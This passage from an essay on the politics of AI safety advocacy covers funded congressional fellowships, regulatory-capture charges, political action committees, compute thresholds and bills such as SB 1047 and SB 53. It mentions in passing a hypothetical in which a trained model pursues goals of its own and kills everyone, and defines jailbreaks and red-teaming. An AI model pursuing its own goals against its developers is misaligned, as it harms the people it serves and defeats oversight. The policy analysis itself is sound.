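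Richard Ngo, then an OpenAI researcher, gave the most general account in July 2024, after the accusations had become common. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* he called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. He added that this does not make its members selfish or their strategies wrong. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring people worried about AI for jobs and grants, recruiting students, and keeping research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the public. He thought the community did more of this than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, feels unusual urgency and responsibility, and focuses on elites.

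Ngo argued that outsiders cannot easily check anyone's motives, so they look at who would gain power and resist accordingly. He counted conspiratorial journalism and the open-source AI movement among the results. He also expected the struggle to get harder as more people saw that control of AI was worth fighting over. He recommended informing the public, preventing concentrations of power, and caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. In an addition to the post, he warned against believing that it is one's job to "ensure" that things go well, because people who believe this try to control everyone else and seek more control when they fail.

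Ngo did not measure how power-seeking other movements are, and most of them also raise money and recruit students. Commenters complained that he said little about his employer, which was seeking far more power than the safety community and might benefit if that community had less influence. He had mentioned that AI companies seek power too, but he thought the public already took this into account. A later reviewer gave the post a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its factual claims but thought any prominent issue in America would become polarized without electoral reform, however cooperatively advocates behaved.

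Still, Ngo's explanation fits what happened to the people accused, who kept describing their good intentions when critics asked about power. It also supports some of the public campaigning that other insiders opposed, because people who protest outside an AI company are hard to accuse of infiltration.

### The congressional fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which came close to the article Samin had imagined. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped create in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Senate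 Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

The article also described Open Philanthropy's ties to the companies. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had taken part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the foundation's senior staff, sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

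Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*), he said that Horizon turned down donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and that fellows and their hosts decided together what to work on. His examples of their work included auditing AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa, and Russian biotechnology.

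An Open Philanthropy web page had told prospective fellows that they would draft legislation and educate members of Congress, and no rule barred them from working on AI law. In practice, their work varied. Senator Todd Young's office told Politico that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but said that the senator made his own decisions.

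The evidence for infiltration is uneven. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Even without screening, a programme described that way would attract people who worried about catastrophe. The fellows were plainly close to the work, and two of them attended a closed Senate forum on AI, but there is no good evidence that they led any senator to a policy he would otherwise have rejected.

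The case is stronger for RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed several policy groups a detailed licensing proposal, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was unfinished, which may well be true, but the request fails Samin's test badly. In October 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny had a motive to exaggerate to his own staff. If he was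 right, RAND had real influence, though officials could still have ignored its advice. RAND denied that funders affected its conclusions.

In December, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AI companies were doing something very similar. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 percent of the money for six new AI fellows in Senate offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science ran the programme, and a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft and OpenAI had suggested it. Horizon had contributed $150,000, and two of the senators who took these fellows already had Horizon fellows. The companies, like Open Philanthropy, said they had no part in choosing fellows.

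Congress could not easily afford technical staff, so it commonly relied on outside money to get them. This makes Horizon look less sinister, but sharing the practice is awkward for advocates who present themselves as a check on industry. The scale of Open Philanthropy's spending also bothered people. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

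Community members disagreed about how fair the coverage was. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, one participant thought it very reasonable to raise the investments, board seats and marriages, and did not think that less trusting people were acting in bad faith. The same person guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other foundations and companies that advise on legislation. Others complained that Politico had held critics to a lower standard than defenders, and that journalists had ignored years of writing about the reasons for fearing AI. Someone replied that the community had written most of it in jargon, for readers who already agreed.

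### Would licensing have protected the leaders?

OpenAI provided the best evidence for the charge of protectionism. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) recounted that OpenAI's chief executive had told Congress that AI companies should meet safety requirements, perhaps through government licensing or registration. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised lawmakers to ask what any company's suggestion would mean for its profits.

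Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in October that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, giving an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers whose systems were less dangerous.

They were talking about different competitors. A start-up that builds small medical models would escape the rules and might gain, as Levine said. A start-up that wants to overtake OpenAI would eventually cross the threshold and need a licence too. How much this protects existing companies depends on how the licensing works. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a frontier training run costs $100 million and compliance costs $2 million. The licence adds 2 percent, which would hardly stop anyone who could afford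 the run. But if regulators can refuse a licence, or take two years to grant one, existing companies have much more protection.

The record is mixed on whether the companies were behind the proposal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the two companies that supposedly stood to gain, said publicly in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The other company's chief executive argued for it.

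On 31 October 2023, opponents of tight control over AI models published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, hosted by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The signatories accepted that openly available models can be abused but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They warned that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. The statement eventually had more than 1,800 signatures, including those of Raji, Schaake, Yann LeCun of Meta, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, and an investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It brought together people who distrusted large technology companies and people who worked for one or invested in its rivals.

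In a written statement to a Senate forum on 6 December, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called rule by a few large corporations one of the gravest AI risks to Americans and predicted that incumbents would exploit licensing at the expense of start-ups. He had an obvious interest, since his firm invests in start-ups. He also claimed that the industry had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, which it had not. Neither his interest nor this error refutes what he said about licensing. Safety advocates who ask people to judge their arguments apart from their donors have to judge Casado's argument apart from his firm's investments.

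The large companies' behaviour is better evidence than anyone's statement. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying campaign against rules for frontier models, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, according to *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, another Politico article. This suggests that such rules would not benefit big technology companies in general. The narrower charge that they would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic survives, because Meta and Nvidia had different interests: Meta gave its models away and Nvidia sold chips to everyone.

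### Anthropic and the political action committees

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks was responding to a post by Clark, and that he mainly blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rebutted the claims and that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman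 defended the company.

Sacks combined the protectionism charge with an attack on the fear of AI itself. Anthropic did lobby for regulation, but he needed to show that the state laws would hurt start-ups more than Anthropic, and that Anthropic supported them for that reason. A short post on X could not establish either. In 2023 the accusation came mostly from academics, watchdogs and investors. Two years later Sacks, a White House official, was making it against a company that many people in the community admired.

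The infiltration charge returned the same year, this time over chip exports. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, so the charge was no longer that a donor was doing favours for the whole AI industry. The Washington Examiner pointed out that one Horizon fellow had worked on supporting export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that Senator Jim Banks had hosted another before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon said that host organisations alone decided what fellows worked on, whereas Zwetsloot had said in 2023 that fellows and hosts decided together. Another Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, extended the complaint to journalism.

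AI money then entered elections directly. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours light regulation, launched in August 2025. It had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A rival, Public First Action, which wanted more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

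Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. The opponents of regulation spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost. In November, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These win rates are not really comparable, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats.

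The protectionism charge made in 2023 is hard to reconcile with the committees' funding, because OpenAI's president was paying to prevent the kind of regulation that would supposedly entrench OpenAI. However, Anthropic was now the largest funder of a political group on the safety side. By 2026 critics could therefore use a campaign finance filing to connect safety advocates with a company, whereas in 2023 they had to trace the connection through grants, investments and a marriage.

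Advocates' ties to companies and donors seem to have done less damage so far than the objection would predict. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, describe Democrats campaigning successfully against the AI industry and its donors, mainly targeting those who wanted less regulation. But there are signs of trouble for the advocates of tougher rules too. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger, which seems unlikely to win over people who distrust AI companies. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, concluded that these advocates had a transparency problem of their own.

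### Whether distance or openness would have helped

If advocates had kept away from the AI companies, they would have removed the easiest evidence of capture but also drawn less attention. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction attracted attention partly because the heads of leading AI companies signed it, and those signatures made the warning look like an industry message. The center had also received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. If only independent academics had signed the same statement, it would have raised less suspicion, but people could have ignored it more easily.

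Keeping their distance from companies and donors would not have helped advocates answer Raji's argument, because a licence affects competition in the same way whoever proposes it. They could only have answered her in the text of a law, with a high threshold, cheap compliance and little discretion for regulators to keep newcomers out. Even a pause has this problem, since a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have left OpenAI with the most powerful model for a while.

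Openness about funding would have answered Skaggs, who objected to concealment, but not Stretton, who thought fellows should stay off any subject in which their funder has an interest. Horizon was already fairly open. Bordelon's October article drew on biographies from its website and on Open Philanthropy's own pages, so more disclosure might only have sped up his reporting. But openness could have fixed problems like the request for secrecy in Alstott's email.

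TechCongress, an older fellowship programme, suggests what a fuller answer to this objection would have involved. Its founder told Bordelon that it had stopped taking corporate money and was wary of applicants who only wanted to work on AI. Horizon could hardly have shared that wariness without giving up much of its purpose, but it could have found a broader set of donors sooner. When the Washington Examiner asked about its funding in 2025, Horizon said that its donors spanned the ideological spectrum, but Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, had given it $11.8 million in 2023 alone.

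Congressional offices seem to have minded less than the critics did. When the Examiner published its article, two years after Politico's, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and many fellows received full-time job offers from their host offices or elsewhere in government.

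## The objection that rushed proposals would become bad law

In early 2023, safety advocates had little to offer that lawmakers could vote for, even lawmakers who trusted them. Most objections to campaigning were that it would fail, but some people in the community feared that a loud campaign would succeed too early and push lawmakers to act before anyone knew what the laws should contain.

A rushed law could go wrong in at least three ways:

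- It could aim at the wrong harm, so that companies obey it and still build a catastrophic system.
- It could age badly, because its authors wrote in a technical detail that progress soon overtook.
- It could use up the will to pass a better law, since politicians who have just dealt with a problem prefer to move on.

The remedies involve trade-offs. Giving a regulator the power to update the rules helps keep a law from becoming outdated, but it alarms people who distrust regulators. Holding out for a strong law avoids wasting political will on a weak one, but may result in no law at all.

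### Rules sold on other dangers

In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, Mikhail Samin worried mainly that advocacy would produce laws aimed at the wrong risks. If advocates kept quiet about extinction and talked instead about bioweapons or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), lawmakers might ban public access to any model that users can jailbreak or that knows enough biology to help someone make a pathogen.

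In Samin's imagined future, this slows the companies down for a while. Then OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks in GPT-6, and Anthropic sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both companies now comply with the law and go on training larger models, until one successfully pursues goals of its own and everyone dies.

Samin thought advocates would by then find the law very hard to change. They would have to win back lawmakers' attention and convince them of a danger that nobody had mentioned before. Officials would have grown used to the law's stated purpose. Some lawmakers might have accepted a delay on the understanding that the economic benefits would follow once the models stopped helping terrorists. Advocates would now be telling them that the country still could not have those benefits, for an unrelated reason. This is an example of lock-in, the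 tendency of a first law to fix aims and institutions that are then hard to change.

Samin had two smaller worries. The first was that governments that hear how dangerous AI is may decide that they want it. He thought they would see it as something like a gun that can kill but also spills out money, so they would try to keep it from criminals and would not imagine it going rogue. The second was that advocates would make mistakes outside their own field. One group predicted on its web page that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet. Samin thought any security expert would dismiss this, and the group made some changes after he talked to them.

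It is doubtful that a badly aimed law makes a good one less likely than no law would. A regulator that already tests models for bioweapons has staff, legal powers and some practice in saying no to companies. One of Samin's commenters thought that even flawed rules would help people see AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight. In the commenter's example, there is an 80 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives gradually, with warning accidents along the way. If flawed regulation has a 50 percent chance of working in that case and none otherwise, its overall chance of working is 40 percent, which looks much better than a strategy with a 5 percent chance of working however dangerous AI arrives.

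On these figures, flawed regulation is the better strategy unless the chance of a gradual arrival falls below 10 percent. But the commenter made the figures up, and the calculation treats the two strategies as independent, while Samin argued that pursuing one damages the other.

Samin moved towards his critics' position. After talking to people who worked in policy, he wrote in a comment that it might be fine to use other dangers to gain access to policymakers, so long as advocates then talked about extinction as well. He had also learned that with many policymakers it is better to start with a draft bill. He later noted that neither the post nor the comment fully represented his views any more.

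### Whether slowing a field needs understanding

In December 2022, Grace had answered a simpler version of the objection, that regulators do not understand advanced AI and so will regulate it badly. She thought ignorance was not much of a handicap if the aim was only to slow a broad field, since wrecking a car takes much less understanding than making it run well. She argued that misguided rules usually slow many things more than anyone hoped, and that public dislike can hold back genetic engineering even if the public has no idea how it works.

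Grace and Samin could both be right about the same law. A clumsy rule on jailbreaks might delay the next model by some months, as Grace would expect, and not affect the one after it, as Samin would expect. The value of such a law therefore depends largely on how useful a short delay would be. Samin wrote that a couple more years would not be enough to solve alignment. Grace thought that even one year could bring a change in geopolitics or public opinion, which might then lead to further years of delay.

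Grace's reply also works only for measures that slow everything related to AI. Most of the detailed proposals of 2023 and 2024, such as licensing, safety testing and emergency shutdowns, required a regulator to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy took a position between the two. He considered laws that would slow AI without otherwise making it safer, such as a rule that copyright's "fair use" exception does not cover text used to train language models. Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that some of these laws might be worth having for the extra time. But he thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI later, during the most dangerous period, and some laws that slow it today do little to create that ability.

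### How ready the proposals were

Muehlhauser published his list on 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the pause letter. It is a good record of the community's proposals at the time. He wanted the government to track advanced chips and to license large computing clusters and the development of frontier models. Developers would have to protect their models from theft, submit to outside testing, and report accidents, as airlines do. He also suggested clearer liability for harm, export controls on the models, security features built into chips, and a way to shut down large clusters quickly, which most data centres lacked, as far as he knew.

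Muehlhauser wrote that none of the 12 ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to put into effect immediately, though experts had begun drafting details for most.

Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran the Center for AI Policy, thought this lack of preparation had wasted an opportunity. He wrote in 2025 that Congress had arguably been ready to act in spring 2023, when it was alarmed by warnings from people like Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, but that the movement had neither a concrete policy nor a network to support one. He was appealing for donations at the time, so he had a reason to stress the value of prepared bills. If he is right, advocates drafted too slowly rather than too quickly, and drafting quietly before 2023 would have served them better than either rushing or staying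 silent.

Thomas Larsen, the Center's first chief executive, had a more detailed plan by the Forum debate in September 2023. His proposed licensing agency would identify the most advanced systems using a combination of rough indicators, namely computing power, model size, spending and predicted capabilities. Software such as weather models and self-driving systems would go through a fast track. The president and eventually Congress would have to confirm an emergency halt. Larsen expected any fixed definition to go out of date, so the agency could change the scope of its own rules. He admitted that the American government had a poor record with safety standards in other fields, though he thought car safety was a success.

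The Center for AI Policy published its full model bill, *Model Legislation*, on 9 April 2024, more than a year after the pause letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, went through much of it clause by clause in *RTFB*.

The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 arithmetic operations would start in the lowest tier, which had no restrictions. Above that level, developers would have to register their training plans in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, they would have to stop training and apply for permits. Developers of high-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights and its release. The highest tier would face even stricter rules. Every year the agency's head would review the thresholds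 for high-concern systems and correct any that were inadequate.

Mowshowitz thought the threshold of 10^24 was too low. The yearly review would consider only whether the thresholds were strict enough, and he thought it should also consider whether they were still necessary. His main criticism was that officials would have too much discretion. They would score each application on a list of factors, including the applicant's reputation, but the bill set no passing score. A company could spend a fortune on a model without knowing whether it would be allowed to release it, and an administration could refuse a permit to somebody it disliked. But he acknowledged that if anyone who met the technical requirements were entitled to a permit, those requirements would have to be strict enough to ensure safety even when a company was determined to get around them.

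The bill's drafters had taken the ageing problem seriously, but their solution frightened people. The libertarian magazine Reason called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism" and complained that it would cover everything from weather forecasting to weapons. That was somewhat unfair, because weather forecasting qualified for a fast-track form of less than two pages. Green-Lowe's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* also corrected a claim that the emergency powers would last six months. They would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

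In April 2025 the Center rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, with more private auditors and less bureaucracy. The government could still block a model's release if it found the audit unsatisfactory. Congress passed neither version, so nobody knows how well the permit system would have worked.

### How a fixed threshold ages

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

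A fixed limit on training computation weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. If efficiency triples every year, it improves 27-fold in three years. A developer who stays just under a limit of 10^26 operations could then train a model that would have needed about 2.7 × 10^27 when the law was written. A model that originally needed the full 10^26 would need only about 3.7 × 10^24.

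Threefold is a reasonable illustration, though estimates vary. Larsen assumed that the computation needed for a dangerous system falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, which would make the three-year figure about 16.

Spending also grows, which partly keeps the threshold useful. Larsen assumed that the computing power available to AI companies quadruples every year, a 64-fold increase over three years. Under that assumption the largest developers soon pass 10^26 and stay above it, which seems to be roughly what happened. In 2024 Scott Alexander described a model of that size as a bit bigger than any in existence, and he expected GPT-5 to qualify. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold and xAI's Grok 3 at several times the threshold. Grok 3 was released in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order.

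How outdated a fixed threshold becomes therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold of 10^26 still works after three years for monitoring the few leading companies, but it works less well every month for catching every model above some level of danger, because smaller developers can reach that level while staying under the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers might avoid a threshold by training one model on another's outputs, or by splitting the work across several places. It also notes that none of the existing rules included an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

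People have proposed both raising and lowering compute thresholds over time. The European law lets officials update its threshold but gives no formula, and there has been a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. One idea in the community in 2023 was a ceiling on training runs that would start at 10^26 and double each year. If efficiency also tripled each year, the effective limit would grow sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. Larsen instead wanted a limit on unmonitored computing that keeps falling, so that it always stays below what a dangerous system needs. Raising the threshold spares ordinary businesses from rules written for earlier frontier systems, while lowering it keeps those systems covered on the assumption that they may still be dangerous.

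### Clark's doubts

Jack Clark of Anthropic had opposed licensing in 2023, and in June 2024 he explained in *Import AI 375* why he had become wary of ambitious proposals more generally (Clark, 2024). He looked back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released only in part in 2019 because he and his colleagues feared misuse. The misuses they had listed did occur, but most came years later, with much better systems, and Clark thought they had so far mattered less than he had expected. The most disruptive use was one they had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content for money.

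He also suspected that the caution had backfired. Other groups built and released similar models partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and he guessed that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published the model. No one could have contained the technology for long either. By his rough estimate, training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 in 2024, a 200-fold fall in five years, or nearly threefold a year. Both cheaper hardware and better methods contributed to that fall.

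Clark concluded that advocates should push a few ideas that are good in almost any future, and avoid designing laws around one confident prediction. He thought that the more a proposal depends on a particular risk, the more power it tends to give a regulator, and that governments seldom give power back ("policy is a ratchet"). He increasingly disagreed with proposals for licences, a worldwide halt and new agencies, and cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seems to have discouraged the construction of American reactors. He warned that people who believe they are fighting for the human race may not notice how unreasonable they sound to everyone else, or how much opposition they are creating.

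Clark expected a first law to be too strong and hard to relax, almost the opposite of Samin's fear that it would be too weak and hard to strengthen. Both assume that laws last. Biden's executive order did not last, but executive orders are unusually easy to revoke. Green-Lowe chose to lobby Congress because it very rarely repeals its own laws, which also makes a bad law from Congress more dangerous.

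The GPT-2 story is weak evidence for the larger conclusion. It is a single case, Clark could only guess at what would have happened otherwise, and a wave of spam is a mild consequence of a bad forecast. Clark knew this, and wrote that significant regulation might prove necessary if AI kept improving as he and his colleagues expected. He objected that nobody had properly weighed its downsides. He was most confident that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. This would also help those who want stronger laws, since a regulator has to know which models are dangerous before it can stop them.

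### SB 1047

The best test of the objection was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 with the Center for AI Safety among its sponsors. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and report serious incidents. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

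By Samin's standard, the bill was fairly well targeted. It covered weapons and cyberattacks, as well as severe harm from a model acting largely on its own. At first, it also addressed the risk of its threshold becoming outdated. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* explained that the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model that matched them through cleverer methods. Alexander was sceptical at first because people on Twitter were saying the bill would ban open-source AI or even all AI. He changed his mind after Mowshowitz read the text closely and found that critics were misrepresenting it.

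Other people who worried about AI risk objected to the bill's details. Anthropic, whose leaders had signed the statement on extinction, wrote to Wiener in July that it would support the bill only if it was changed. It did not want the state to dictate safety practices or punish companies before any harm had occurred. It also opposed creating a new regulatory agency, much as Clark had the month before.

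Wiener accepted much of this in August. He dropped the new agency, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Earlier amendments had removed the clause about equivalent models and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. That reassured small developers, who could now tell whether the law applied to them, but the bill no longer covered models that better algorithms had made equally capable for less money. Instead, a state body could revise the threshold from 2027.

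The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. This is the ageing objection again, but it may not have been decisive. Green-Lowe says that members of Congress from California pressured Newsom. Newsom also signed another law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations exactly a year later.

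SB 1047 is a poor example of a rushed bill becoming bad law, because its supporters spent months revising it in response to criticism and it never became law. The amendments won over Anthropic, which already took the risk seriously, but not the governor.

### The narrower laws that followed

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is mostly about transparency. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. The law does not set a safety standard for them to meet. The state's technology department can advise the legislature to change the definitions as the technology develops.

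New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the same year. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the version sent to Governor Kathy Hochul covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceeded a certain level of computing power. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois legislators took up their own bill, SB 315.

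LawAI, a legal research institute, had defended both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act against critics of their drafting. It agreed that the critics had often found real flaws, but argued that these did not justify rejecting the bills, because no law is perfect and both were much better than the average AI bill. It predicted that if they failed, the likely result would be a worse law or none. California enacted SB 53 within a year of SB 1047's failure. Someone who shares Clark's fear of overreach could reasonably call SB 53 an improvement, while someone who wanted the state to have the power to keep a dangerous model off the market would call it a worse law, as LawAI predicted.

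Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends starting with transparency. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, he argues that disclosure will give policymakers the evidence for stricter rules later, and that overly prescriptive laws may turn into "safety theater". The article replies that Amodei also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time for a second law. This reply seems right but limited. Starting with a small law makes sense if there is time to learn from it, so people who expect powerful AI soon have less reason to be patient about drafting.

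Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, try to avoid the choice by recommending that governments hold off on heavy regulation for now and build their capacity to act. Green-Lowe wanted some of the same capacity for a different reason. He wrote that if the government decided tomorrow to halt advanced AI, it would not know who owned the chips, and it would need at least several months to hire experts and start giving orders.

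### Whether the early laws used up the will

Legislative activity did not fall after SB 53, as it should have if early laws exhausted politicians' interest. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. Like the state laws, it would require frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks, but LawAI notes that it would also have independent auditors regularly judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. The LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, written after a section-by-section reading of the 269-page draft, calls it the best-drafted federal AI bill to date.

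This counts against the idea that politicians pass one AI law and lose interest. It does not prove that weak laws lead to stronger ones, because several things besides the state laws could explain it, including more capable models and more public alarm.

Lock-in looks like the more serious danger. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that the draft would also limit what states can do. OpenAI made a similar proposal that week, asking Congress to write the recent and pending state measures, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). California settled for disclosure after a stronger bill had failed. Under a plan like OpenAI's, the state could not try again for the stronger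 bill, and advocates would have to get one from Congress.

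## The objection that campaigning would turn machine-learning researchers away

Some members of the AI safety community feared that a campaign to slow AI down would turn away machine-learning researchers, the group whose help they needed most. Most of the people who could work out how to make advanced AI safe are machine-learning researchers. So are most of the people who can judge whether a company's safety framework is any good, and a safety law needs people who can do that.

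The objection assumes that researchers have more influence over AI than safety advocates do, that researchers would see a slowdown as an attack on their work, and that safety work needs their goodwill. The second assumption depends on what campaigners ask for, since a rule about reporting accidents threatens a researcher much less than a halt to training. The third depends on how much one expects from technical research. Someone who thinks that nobody will solve alignment in the time available has little to lose by offending researchers who might have worked on it.

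### The argument before 2023

In 2016, users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed why people who feared AI were not trying to slow it down. One argued that any attempt would antagonise most AI researchers and hardly slow them, so it was better to make allies of them and get them to care about safety. Another agreed, saying that researchers' opinions of AI safety ranged from "this is stupid but I don't care" to thinking it really important while carrying on with AI research. If word got around that safety advocates wanted to slow research, this commenter predicted, researchers who dismissed AI safety would no longer be indifferent, and those who sympathised would decide that the advocates were out to get them. The commenter thought it unwise even to discuss the idea on a public forum, and compared doing so to telling everyone under a totalitarian regime that the regime ought to be toppled.

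That comparison annoyed one critic who otherwise agreed with the conclusion. The critic wrote that AI researchers were scientists, not tyrants, and that some of their families might have fled the Soviet Union. These researchers remembered the panics over genetically modified crops and video games, the critic argued, and could easily mistake a considered worry about AI for another panic.

The critic also thought that slowing AI was a poor use of effort. If slower progress has a 60 percent chance of doing good and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, a slowdown is worth only a fifth of what it would be worth if it were certain to help. The critic thought safety research was so small a field that a little extra effort there would make a much larger difference.

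Someone replied that the size of the AI field could be a reason to slow it. With the same effort, advocates might raise spending on safety from $1 million to $10 million, or reduce spending on general AI research from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. The reduction is larger in dollars, at $100 million compared with $9 million, but it shrinks general research by 1 percent, while the increase multiplies safety research by ten. Which is better depends on whether the absolute gap between the two fields or their ratio matters. Research usually has diminishing returns, which is a reason to spend on the smaller field. The figures were only illustrations, and nobody in the discussion had evidence about how researchers would react.

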